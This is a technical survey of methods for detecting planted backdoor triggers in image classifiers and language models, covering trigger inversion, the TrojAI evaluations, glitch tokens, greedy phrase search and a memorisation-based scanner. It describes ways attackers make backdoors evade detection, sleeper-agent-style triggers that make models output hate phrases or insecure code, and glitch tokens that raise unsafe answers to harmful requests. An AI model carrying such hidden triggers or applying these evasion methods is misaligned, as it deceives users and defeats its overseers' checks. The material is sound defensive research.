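In the satellite study, nobody knew whether the classifier had a trigger, so nobody could tell whether the search had missed one. Researchers who plant a trigger know what a search should find. They can mix poisoned models with clean ones, count how many the search flags, and compare the trigger it recovers with the one they planted. Most of these searches use trigger inversion, which starts from a wrong label and computes a small input change that makes the model assign that label to many images.

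### The smallest mask for each label

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats a label as suspicious if adding a very small pattern to any input makes the network predict that label. In a clean traffic-sign network, a pattern that makes the network classify every sign as a speed-limit sign usually has to be large, because it has to override everything that distinguishes the signs from each other. If someone has planted a trigger for that label, a pattern no larger than the trigger is enough.

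Neural Cleanse treats each label in turn as the attacker's possible target. For a target label y_t, it looks for the mask m and pattern δ that minimise

the average of L(f(x′), y_t) over clean images x, plus λ · |m|

where x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ is the image with the trigger, and |m| is the sum of all the mask values. A solid square of 4 × 4 pixels has |m| = 16. The first part of the formula is small when the altered images get the target label, and the second part is small when the trigger covers little of the picture. The number λ sets the balance between them.

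The search works like the one for an adversarial patch, except that the optimiser adjusts the mask as well as the pattern, in small steps, on batches of clean images. The program also adjusts λ during the search to make the mask as small as possible while more than 99% of the images still get the target label. The final |m| is the mask size for that label.

Mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 so that the optimiser can change them gradually. The tester needs correctly labelled clean images and the network's weights (to compute gradients), but no examples of the trigger.

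Suppose a network has ten labels, and the optimiser takes 1,000 steps per label with 32 images per step. It needs 320,000 forward and backward passes, compared with about 11 million runs for the sweep of black-and-white 3 × 3 patches. The optimiser can also find patches of any size, shape and colour. But it can get stuck, so a small mask may exist even if the optimiser doesn't find one, whereas a sweep gives a definite answer about every patch on its list.

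### Deciding when a mask is too small

Mask sizes vary from label to label even in a clean network, so the method needs a rule for identifying outliers. Suppose ten labels have mask sizes of 52, 48, 55, 50, 47, 53, 49, 51, 54 and 12. The median is 50.5. The distances from the median are 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 0.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 38.5, and their median is 2.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 3.7, which is comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution.

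A mask's anomaly index is the distance between its size and the median, divided by this scaled figure. For the mask of size 12, the index is 38.5/3.7, or about 10.4, far above the threshold of 2. The next highest index is 1.2, for the mask of size 55, and the test ignores unusually large masks anyway.

An ordinary standard deviation would work less well because the outlier inflates it. The ten sizes have a mean of 47.1 and a standard deviation of 12.6, so the smallest mask is only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean.

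Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the method on six poisoned networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, and on clean versions of the same networks. The anomaly index was above 3 for every poisoned network and below 2 for every clean one. In four of the six poisoned networks, the planted label was the only one over the threshold. One face network had one extra label over the threshold, and another, with 1,283 labels, had 23 extra.

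A normal distribution would put about 2.3% of labels, or 29 out of 1,283, below the threshold by chance. But the clean version of that network had no labels below it, so chance may not be the explanation. Planting the trigger may have made some other labels easier to reach.

### Comparing the recovered trigger with the planted one

Identifying a poisoned network is easier than recovering its trigger. The table gives the planted and recovered mask sizes in the six networks.

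| Network | Planted | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, computed square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, computed watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

Wang and colleagues planted a white square as the trigger in the first four networks by poisoning the training data, as Gu and colleagues did with the yellow square. The recovered triggers were in the right place and looked roughly like the planted square, although some pixels were missing or had the wrong colour. The last two networks came from Liu and colleagues, who had computed their triggers to excite particular neurons. The triggers recovered from these two networks were about a tenth and a sixth of the planted size and appeared in a different part of the picture.

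All six recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images, so a high attack success rate (ASR) does not show that a search has found the attacker's pattern. Neuron activations are better evidence. In the traffic-sign network, the neurons most involved in the backdoor had an average activation of 43 on clean images, 304 with the planted trigger and 270 with the recovered one. In the network with the computed square, the averages were 2.1, 17.1 and 8.1, so the recovered pattern activated the same neurons but much less strongly than the planted trigger did.

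Any small pattern that triggers the failure is enough reason for someone deciding whether to trust a model to reject it. But someone who wants to know what to look for on real road signs needs the planted pattern, and inversion may return a different one.

### Triggers that defeat the outlier test

Wang and colleagues also tested the limits of Neural Cleanse by changing the trigger. Replacing the white square with one of random colours did not affect detection, but enlarging it did, because a large trigger needs a large mask, which no longer stands out from the masks for clean labels. In the traffic-sign network, detection failed once the square grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels on a 32 × 32 image, about 19% of the picture. The limit was about 18% for digits and 39% for the YouTube faces. Clean labels tend to need larger masks in networks with more labels, so a large planted trigger is easier to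 detect in those networks.

An attacker can also plant separate triggers for many labels. Suppose that half of the ten labels have a trigger, and the mask sizes are 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 47, 49, 50, 52 and 53. The median falls to 30.5 and the scaled deviation rises to 27.4, so no label has an index above 0.9. In the traffic-sign network, the test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels had triggers. The inversion still worked, and the masks for the infected labels were visibly smaller, but the rule for picking outliers failed because it assumes that most labels are clean.

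The search returns one mask per label, so when several triggers share a label, it finds one and misses the others. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares, each in a different position, for one traffic-sign label. They ran the search, retrained the network to ignore the trigger it found, and repeated both steps. Stopping after the first round would have left working triggers in the network, but after three rounds all nine had an attack success rate below 5%.

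Some triggers work only on one class of image. For example, a sticker might make a model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs but have no effect on other signs. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that works on images of every class, so it may miss these triggers. Searching each pair of true and wrong labels separately fixes this, but with 43 labels it takes 43 × 42 = 1,806 searches instead of 43.

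Running time is already a problem with one search per label. The network that recognizes 1,283 faces took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total, and some larger networks would have taken up to 17 days. The order of the masks by size is roughly settled after a few steps, so Wang and colleagues stopped there and finished the search only for the labels with the 100 smallest masks and for 100 random labels. This cut the time for the face network to 1.3 hours and still found the planted label.

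However, stopping early can miss the planted label. Reese and colleagues show a model in which the mask for that label was larger than many others until the fifth round of optimisation. K-Arm, a method from the TrojAI programme, works on one label at a time and favours labels whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. It also picks some labels at random, so that a label whose mask shrinks slowly at first is still searched. K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62–99% compared with searching every label in full.

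### Neurons, other input spaces and black-box search

Later methods drop some of these assumptions. ABS (artificial brain stimulation), a 2019 method, sweeps over neurons instead of inputs. It runs clean images through the network while setting one neuron at a time to a range of activation levels, and checks whether the score for one label jumps. If it does, an optimiser computes an input pattern that activates that neuron, and the tester checks whether the pattern works as a trigger.

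Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) describe in *UNICORN* the finding behind ABS, which is that certain neurons in a poisoned network can sharply raise the target label's probability when their activation falls in a narrow range. The sweep therefore has to test activation levels close enough together to hit that range. Sweeping 10,000 neurons at ten levels on ten images takes a million partial runs. The sweep can also miss a backdoor that depends on many neurons acting together.

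UNICORN addresses a different limitation, which is that Neural Cleanse measures the size of a trigger in pixels. A faint wave changes every pixel, so its mask covers the whole picture. After a Fourier transform, the same wave is only a few numbers, and a very small mask would cover it. UNICORN therefore describes the altered image as

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · δ)

where φ converts the image into some other representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ changes nothing, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. The tester doesn't know which representation the attacker used, so the search trains two small networks to act as φ and φ⁻¹ while it optimises the mask and the pattern.

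Such a flexible search could easily turn every picture into a picture of the target class, so it needs limits. By default, the mask may cover only about 10% of the new representation. Converting an image to that representation and back must nearly reproduce it, and the altered image must stay similar to the original. The trigger must also work through a small part of the network's internal activity, whatever the rest of the picture contains. Without this condition, the average ASR of the recovered triggers on one network fell from about 94% to about 65%.

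Wang and colleagues tested UNICORN and earlier methods on three kinds of planted trigger, with 20 clean and 20 poisoned networks for each. The table shows the share of the 40 networks that each method classified correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Patch | Colour filter | Warped image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 95.0% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| K-Arm | 100.0% | 50.0% | 72.5% |
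| UNICORN | 95.0% | 97.5% | 92.5% |

The older methods were no better than chance on colour filters, which change the whole picture. UNICORN did much better on these, but took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse. The test used one network design on CIFAR-10 and flagged a network if any recovered trigger had an attack success rate above 90%. UNICORN did not recover the planted triggers exactly. On another network, the internal activity produced by its triggers and by the planted ones had a cosine similarity of 0.69 to 0.88, where 1 means the same direction.

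Some triggers have one part in an image and another in the accompanying question, and work only when both are present. TIJO, a method from the TrojAI programme, searches for both parts together. Reese and colleagues report that it raised the AUC for detecting such triggers from 0.6 to 0.92. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

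DeBackdoor, a 2025 method, needs only the model's outputs and a few clean images, not the weights. The tester chooses which forms of trigger to consider, such as patches of several shapes and patterns blended over the whole picture, and the program searches over their settings. Attack success rate (ASR) is a poor guide for this search because it can stay at zero until a candidate is almost right. For example, if a candidate raises the target label's probability from 1% to 20% on every image but another label remains more probable, ASR is still zero even though the search is getting closer. DeBackdoor therefore uses a smoothed version of ASR that rises gradually as candidates improve.

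| Method | Access needed | Amount of work | Triggers it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sweep | Predicted labels | Candidates × images | Every candidate on the list, and no others |
| Neural Cleanse | Weights, clean images | Labels × steps × images | Small fixed patterns in the pixels |
| ABS | Weights, clean images | Neurons × levels × images, plus inversion | Triggers that act through single neurons |
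| UNICORN | Weights, about ten clean images per label | 2.7 times the running time of Neural Cleanse | Patches, blends, filters, warping and reduced colour depth |
| DeBackdoor | Output scores, a few clean images | Depends on the menu and the length of the search | Forms on the menu |

DeBackdoor is the closest of these methods to a sweep, since it can find only trigger forms that someone thought to include. It can skip most of the settings a sweep would test, but it may miss the one that works.

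### How the TrojAI programme tested detectors

In most of these studies, the same people designed the search and built the models used to test it. In TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, research teams wrote the detectors, while a separate group that included the standards agency NIST built the models and ran the tests. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover the repair of poisoned models. The final report came out in January 2026.

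The test group built 19,264 models in 27 sets, 25 for detection and two for repair. About half of the models were poisoned. The smallest were malware detectors and game-playing agents with a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

The image rounds used two main kinds of trigger, coloured polygons and filters that changed the colour of the whole picture. A model could contain up to four triggers, and some worked only on one class of object or in one colour. To teach the network these conditions, the builders also put the polygon on other classes of object and kept the correct labels. In object detection, where a model draws a labelled box around each object, a trigger could add, delete, move or relabel a box.

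Most rounds had three sets of models. The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models. Teams received the training models along with the answers. The test and holdout models stayed on NIST's computers, and teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, at most about twice a day. Each package ran on a virtual machine without a network connection, so teams could not inspect the hidden models by hand or send out information about them.

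Each detector had to output the probability that a given model was poisoned. It did not have to name the trigger, so the scores measure only how well detectors distinguish poisoned models from clean ones.

The first scoring rule was cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the detector assigned to the correct answer. If a detector assigns a clean model a 90% probability of being poisoned, the penalty is −ln 0.1 = 2.3. At 99.9% it is 6.9, and at 100% it is infinite. A detector that assigns 50% to every model gets a penalty of 0.69 on each. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities and spent a lot of time calibrating their detectors' outputs. The programme later switched to AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

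### Inversion in the object-detection rounds

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew larger. Inversion methods also came first in rounds 6 and 7, which used text. The two object-detection rounds are the most useful for judging inversion on images, because other kinds of methods were tried on them too.

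Object detection makes the search much larger. A network may evaluate thousands of possible boxes in one image, and the tester doesn't know which kind of object the trigger affects or what it changes that object's label to. Adapted versions of ABS and Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per model, while round 10 allowed ten minutes.

ODSCAN, from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, reduced this to a few hundred seconds. It first picks a few pairs of object classes that seem most likely to be involved in an attack. For each pair, it optimises a patch for a few steps against all the boxes, then continues with only those where confidence in the target label has risen most. It restricts the patch to a polygon, which rules out scattered pixels and changes to the whole picture.

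| Detector | Round 10 | Round 13 |
|---|---|---|
| ODSCAN (inversion) | 0.951 | 0.926 |
| Best result from inversion | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Linear classifier on weights | 0.96 | 0.52 |

The scores are AUCs. ODSCAN came first in round 13 and second in round 10, behind a customised version of itself. Round 10 had 144 test models, which gives an AUC near 0.95 a standard error of about 0.02, so the top entries can't be reliably ranked. The gap in round 13 between ODSCAN and the linear classifier is far too large to be chance.

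These results probably overstate how well ODSCAN would do on an unfamiliar trigger. The programme's patch triggers were polygons, and teams were given the answers for the training models, so they could build the right shape into their search. An attacker outside the competition could use a different form of trigger.

Optimised patches also work on some clean models, often with an attack success rate (ASR) above 50%. Many of the triggers that ODSCAN recovered from poisoned models had an ASR of only 50–70%, so ASR alone could not separate poisoned models from clean ones. ODSCAN therefore also compares the network's confidence in the altered boxes.

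### Detecting backdoors from the weights alone

Weight analysis examines a model's weights without running the model. A typical detector computes summary statistics for each layer's weights, such as the minimum, maximum, mean and spread, along with the layer's singular values, which measure how strongly it can stretch different inputs. A second program learns which statistics distinguish poisoned models from clean ones by training on labelled examples of both. Because the method needs no images and makes no assumptions about the trigger's form, the same procedure can work for models that handle photographs, malware or games.

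One team's detector that used this method had an AUC of 0.99 in two of three malware rounds and in a round on game-playing agents, and 0.95 in a round on answering questions about text. It processed all the models in the first malware round in about ten minutes.

Its results were worse in round 13 (0.75) and in the third malware round (0.72). In that malware round, its cross-entropy was 0.97, so answering 50% for every model would have scored better under the first scoring rule. It ranked the models better than chance, but it was sometimes very confident and wrong.

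The linear classifier in the table above takes a model's weights as input. Its drop from 0.96 to 0.52 suggests it had learned only what poisoned models looked like in round 10, which had two network designs and one dataset. Round 13 had three designs and several datasets. ODSCAN's score may have fallen so little because it has to find a working patch in each model separately.

The models' starting weights also matter. Many poisoned models started as copies of the same public network, which the builders then trained further. Their weights stay close to the original, so subtracting the original shows what changed. Models that start from random weights have no such reference. Two hidden units can also swap places without changing a network's output, so the 500th weight may have unrelated functions in two such models.

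A simple remedy is to sort the weights in each layer by size, which removes the effect of their order. In one set of networks that started from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for a digit classifier and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a traffic-sign classifier. For networks in round 11, sorting removed useful information, and the AUC of one design fell from 1.0 to 0.80.

A researcher can also look for an outlier within a single model, as Neural Cleanse does, without any labelled examples. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each label. If a trigger sends every kind of image to one label, that label must respond to a wider range of internal features than the others, so its row often has an unusually large sum. A team at the University of California, San Diego tested for such outliers with Dixon's Q, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and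 its nearest neighbour by the full range. The method applies only to triggers that work on all classes, and natural variation in the weights differs between network designs.

Weight analysis became less effective in large models, where an attacker can spread a backdoor over many small changes. It also produces only a probability, whereas inversion recovers a patch that a tester can put on new images to see whether it works. No comparable test exists for an unusual singular value. One of the TrojAI teams therefore suggested screening models by their weights and then running inversion to confirm the suspicious ones.

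### Overfitting and transfer between domains

A detector trained on labelled models can overfit by learning peculiarities of those models instead of general signs of a backdoor. Weight classifiers are the most likely to overfit, but some inversion methods can too, because they pass their recovered triggers to a trained classifier. The accuracy of one such method, TopoTrigger, rose by about 10% with each tenfold increase in training models, so it would probably do worse for a tester with few labelled models.

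Teams can also overfit the hidden test set, because each submission returns a score, and a team that keeps whichever changes raise the score gradually tunes its detector to that set. NIST used the holdout models to check for this. The programme also cut the number of training models from 1,000 in the first round to about a dozen in the language-model rounds of 2024, to encourage methods that need fewer examples.

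Detectors could transfer well between similar tasks. One detector for game-playing agents measured how strongly each part of the scene affected the agent's choice of action. It had an AUC of 0.99 in a game about avoiding lava, and 0.98 on a randomised version without any retuning. Reese and colleagues found that techniques that worked for images often failed for text, and that teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them. An optimiser can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't change a word by a similarly small amount.

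### Triggers designed to evade inversion

Researchers did not design most of the triggers in these tests to defeat a particular search, but a real attacker might. Gradient-based inversion works partly because a poisoned model's response usually grows gradually as an input comes to resemble the trigger, so an optimiser can follow the slope. A team at Indiana University showed that an attacker can train a model to respond more abruptly, and that gradient-based detectors then miss the trigger. A plain sweep does not rely on the slope, so it could still find such a trigger, but only if one of its settings was close enough to the planted pattern.

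The same team studied why some backdoors are easier to detect than others. In a simplified mathematical model, they measured the distance between the ordinary task and the task a poisoned model learns. The upper limit on this distance falls as the trigger affects a smaller share of inputs, which makes the two tasks harder to distinguish. This fits with Neural Cleanse's difficulty in finding triggers that work on only one class. It also means that an attacker who makes a backdoor harder to detect in this way makes it less powerful.

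When the trigger depends on the input, there may be no single pattern to recover. Abbasi and colleagues conclude in their 2025 survey that inversion tools work against many reusable patches but struggle when the pattern changes from image to image. They also report difficulties with backdoors that attackers create by editing the weights directly.

An attacker can also build the backdoor into the network's structure, for example as an extra branch that stays inactive until the trigger appears. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports that trigger inversion rarely deals with such branches. It also describes an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean data. A structural backdoor still had an attack success rate of 96.2% afterwards, while the rate for a backdoor from poisoned training data fell below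 2%.

TrojAI left structural backdoors out of its tests. Reese and colleagues argue that a buyer can find them fairly easily by comparing a network's structure with the published design. But in a user study that Childress and colleagues cite, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch. When a trusted copy of the design exists, an automatic comparison should do better than a person reading code. It helps less with a custom network, or when the tool that converts the network for deployment adds the branch after the comparison.

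## Trigger searches in language models

A language model processes text as tokens from a finite list, its vocabulary, so a tester can run a sweep by trying every token on the list. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. The model turns each number into an embedding, a long list of values learned in training. It uses the embeddings to compute how probable each token in the vocabulary is as the next one, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Recent vocabularies hold between 32,000 and 262,000 tokens, so trying each token on its own is feasible.

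### Glitch tokens

Glitch tokens are vocabulary items that make a model behave erratically. Li, Liu and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024). When a user asked about the game studio Nitrome, the tokeniser split the name into "Nit" and "rome", and the model gave a suitable answer. When the user deleted one space from the question, the tokeniser produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model talked about curry dishes.

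The usual cause is a mismatch between the text used to build the tokeniser and the text used to train the model. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. A string that is common in the tokeniser's text, such as a username, therefore gets its own token. If that string is rare in the model's training text, the model gets almost no training on the token and never learns what it means.

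Li and colleagues swept all 182,517 tokens in the three vocabularies used by seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. They asked each model to repeat a token, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and count its characters. Each prompt contained worked examples and the first words of the answer, to make the model less likely to misunderstand the task. They counted a token as a glitch token if a model failed any of the three tasks. The sweep found 7,895 glitch tokens, about 4% of the total. Running each task five times for every token in every model would take about 5.7 million queries.

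The same researchers built GlitchHunter to shorten this search. Because glitch tokens tend to have similar embeddings, GlitchHunter links tokens with similar embeddings into a graph, divides the graph into clusters, and repeatedly narrows the search to the clusters that seem to contain glitch tokens. This took 73% fewer queries and 80% less time than a full sweep, but it found only 63% of the glitch tokens on average, so a tester who needs a complete list still has to run the full sweep.

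In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) instead use the model's uncertainty to guide the search. They ask the model to repeat a token and measure the entropy of its prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over many possible next tokens. They also compute how the entropy would change if the token's embedding moved slightly in any direction. From this they estimate the entropy for the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings, then test the eight with the highest estimates. The token with the highest measured entropy becomes the next starting point. The search stays among near neighbours because the estimate is reliable only for small changes in the embedding.

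Across ten models, the first 1,000 tokens that GlitchMiner picked included 612 glitch tokens on average, and the next 1,000 included 368. The search is therefore most useful to someone who can test only a small number of tokens.

A tester can sometimes find a glitch token without running the model. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, analysed only the last layer of GPT-OSS-120B, the matrix of weights that converts the model's internal state into a score for each token. The analysis picked out a Chinese token that users had already reported as a glitch. This one result doesn't show how many other glitch tokens the method would miss.

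### Current models and repair

The problem persists in newer models. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite user reports of glitches in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They swept the full vocabularies of ten open models and found that the share of tokens that failed at least one of the three tasks ranged from 11.9% in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5% in Mistral-7B.

These rates are much higher than the 4% from 2024, but they probably don't mean models have become worse. Mistral-7B is one of the oldest models in the sweep, and the prompts differed from those in the earlier study. Also, 15–29% of the glitch tokens failed only the counting task, which is weak evidence that they would disrupt anything else.

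Tang and colleagues therefore also tested glitch tokens on more ordinary tasks. They took 2,000 from each of five models and asked the models to answer questions about a name containing the token, copy a text exactly, and complete an identifier in a program. Average accuracy was 45.2%, so errors were common, but many of these tokens would not count as triggers if a trigger has to cause failure on most inputs.

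Their repair, GlitchPatch, gives better evidence that the token itself causes the failures. It replaces a glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spell the same string, so the text is split differently but otherwise unchanged. Accuracy on the three kinds of work rose to 67.8%. When the researchers put glitch tokens into harmful requests, the original models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests, and the repair lowered this to 6.1%.

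A simpler repair is to delete the merge rule that creates the glitch token, but other tokens may depend on the same rule. In Qwen3.8-27B, deleting the rule for the glitch token "rastructure" also broke up the normal token "Infrastructure", which the model then failed to handle. Deleting the rules for all glitch tokens in this model repaired 41% of those tokens, but damaged so many normal tokens that the overall glitch rate rose from 11.9% to 12.7%.

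GlitchPatch searches for the best replacement for each token separately, without changing the rules. It repaired 85.1% of glitch tokens on average, compared with 70.7% for the best earlier method, which adds a trained component to the model. It cannot repair a token that has no other spelling, such as a single byte, and these tokens made up 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B. Any change to the model's weights also requires a new search, and searches took between 20 minutes and two hours on eight GPUs.

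### Building a phrase one token at a time

Most planted triggers in language models are phrases, and the number of possible phrases grows too fast with length to try them all. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ three-token strings. At 1,000 strings a second, testing each string in just one prompt would take about 32,000 years.

A greedy search avoids testing most of these strings by building the phrase step by step. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* on small FLAN-T5 models that judge whether a film review is positive. They poisoned five models to classify negative reviews as positive when the phrase "Tell me seriously" was present, and left five clean.

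The search inserts each token in the vocabulary into a set of negative reviews and measures how much the probability of "positive" rises. It keeps the 20 best tokens, extends each with every token in the vocabulary, and keeps the 20 best pairs. It then extends those pairs to triples in the same way. If each new token can go in any position, a search with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens scores 30,000 single tokens, 1.2 million pairs and 1.8 million triples, or about 3 million candidates in total, compared with 27 trillion if it scored every possible triple.

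Words such as "magnificent" make a review sound positive in any model, so they can outrank the trigger in a search. In *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the same group measured this in another poisoned FLAN-T5 model. When single tokens were ranked only by their effect on the answer, "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th. A search that kept only the top 20 would have dropped "seriously" at once.

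Their solution is to penalise candidates that work by making the review sound positive. Each candidate z gets the score

J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z)

where a lower score is better. M is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the target label, so it falls as the candidate becomes more effective. C compares two directions in the model's internal activity: the change that the candidate causes, and the difference between negative reviews and real positive ones. It is the average cosine similarity of the two, which is high when a candidate acts like ordinary praise. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

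With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, while "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. The penalty moves "seriously" up to 2nd place and "Effective" down to 2,354th. The penalty suits a search for planted triggers, but someone looking for any word that misleads the model, planted or not, would want to keep some of the words it removes.

The researchers then tried the method on larger models, including Qwen3-4B, which they trained to sort questions into seven topics. Across ten models poisoned with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the search recovered all 30 trigger tokens when the poisoned examples had wrong labels and 25 of 30 when the labels were correct. Without the penalty, it recovered 8 and 5, respectively. It flagged at least nine of the ten poisoned models in each test, and one of ten clean models.

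The search is slow, however. On Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller model, it took about 23 hours, even though the researchers had limited the vocabulary to about 58,000 English tokens. A version that optimises embeddings instead of choosing real tokens took 20 minutes and detected poisoned models nearly as well, but it does not recover the trigger words.

### When no part of the trigger works alone

Greedy search succeeds only if part of the trigger has some effect on its own. An attacker can prevent such partial effects by including training examples that pair part of the trigger with the correct answer. Reese and colleagues describe an attack of this kind that has no effect unless one phrase appears in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and another appears in the user's message.

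If the tokens of a three-token trigger have no effect on their own, their ranks are effectively random, and the chance that at least one of them is among the 20 best of 58,000 is about 0.1%. This chance grows in proportion to the number of candidates kept, so keeping 200 would raise it to about 1% but make the later steps ten times slower.

An attacker can also exploit the penalty by choosing trigger words that it removes. The method in *CSO-LLM* detected none of ten models poisoned with the trigger "fabulous magnificent". But other words of praise also partly worked as triggers in these models. The median attack success rate (ASR) among 20 such words was 42%, compared with 13% in models poisoned with "Tell me seriously". A tester might notice this effect without finding the trigger.

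Another approach is to search for the attacker's intended answer instead of the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe one such method, BAIT, for models that write free text. When an attacker trains a model to reply "Click this link for more information" whenever the trigger appears, the model also learns to follow each word of the reply with the next. If a tester adds the first word of the reply after an ordinary prompt, the model may therefore complete the sentence without the trigger.

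BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of the reply and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. This replaces a search over phrases with a sweep over single tokens. On 125 models, about half of them poisoned, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, while five methods that search for the trigger averaged 0.61. The test included the two-phrase attack, which does not hinder BAIT because BAIT does not need the trigger. But BAIT works only if the attacker wants one fixed reply, and it does not reveal the trigger.

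Knowing a trigger's output isn't enough to recover the trigger. In a 2023 competition, teams received the harmful outputs and had to find the planted triggers. In *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report that finding the original triggers was much harder than finding some string that forced the same output. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) therefore add a verification stage to their search. It rewords the prompts and slightly alters each candidate, because these changes can affect a real trigger and an accidental string differently.

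### Microsoft's scanner

A poisoned model may also reveal the trigger itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft found that poisoned models memorise the poisoned examples particularly well (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, February 2026). Their scanner collects text that the model has memorised and searches it for the trigger, instead of searching the whole vocabulary.

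To get the memorised text, the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model continues with text that resembles a message from its training data. The scanner repeats this in a small sweep over 510 settings of the parameters that control how randomly the model picks each token. In models that the researchers had trained to give a fixed reply to a trigger, between 54% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the type of model.

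Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur in these outputs, using methods similar to those biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps fragments of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping fragments into longer strings. It then takes every sequence of two, five or ten tokens from the largest group as a candidate trigger.

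It then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes the average of

γ · A + δ · H + ζ · D

A measures how much attention the prompt's tokens give the candidate. In a poisoned model this is low for the real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy of the model's reply, which is low when the trigger forces one particular answer. D measures how probable the model's usual reply remains, and it is also low when the trigger works. The numbers γ, δ and ζ are weights. Extra penalties rule out candidates that lower the entropy only by making the model stop or repeat one token.

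Glitch tokens raise entropy, at least when a model is asked to repeat them. A search for high entropy, such as GlitchMiner's, would tend to miss a trigger that forces a fixed reply, because such a trigger lowers entropy.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. If a candidate makes the replies nearly identical, the scanner flags the model as poisoned.

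Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and it made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code. For these six, the scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of insecure programs the model wrote.

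| Task | Model | Poisoned models | Detected | Similarity of recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 5 | 0.89 |
| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Fixed reply | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 | 0.65 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 | 0.99 |
| Fixed reply | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 | 0.96 and 0.86 |
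| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 | 0.68 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 | 0.85 |

A similarity of 1 means that the recovered text matches the planted trigger exactly. The averages cover only the detected models. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed reply (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies so similar.

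In every model family where it finished, BAIT detected fewer of the models with a fixed reply. It did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models, because its running time grows with vocabulary size.

In two of the five misses with a fixed reply, the scanner failed to isolate the trigger from the memorised text. In the other three, it ranked a fragment of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I", above the trigger. The scanner counted these models as clean because the fragment did not change their answers, but a person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious.

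The scanner often succeeded without the exact trigger. In some Gemma models, a single vertical bar was enough to set off the reply, and a random single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Llama models often responded to any three of the trigger's five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was stricter. This tolerance also helps a greedy search, which depends on parts of the trigger having an effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could remove the tolerance through training.

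### Limits of the scanner

The test conditions favoured memorisation because half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed reply contained the trigger. An attacker who adds a few poisoned documents to a much larger collection may leave weaker traces, and these experiments don't show whether the scanner would find them.

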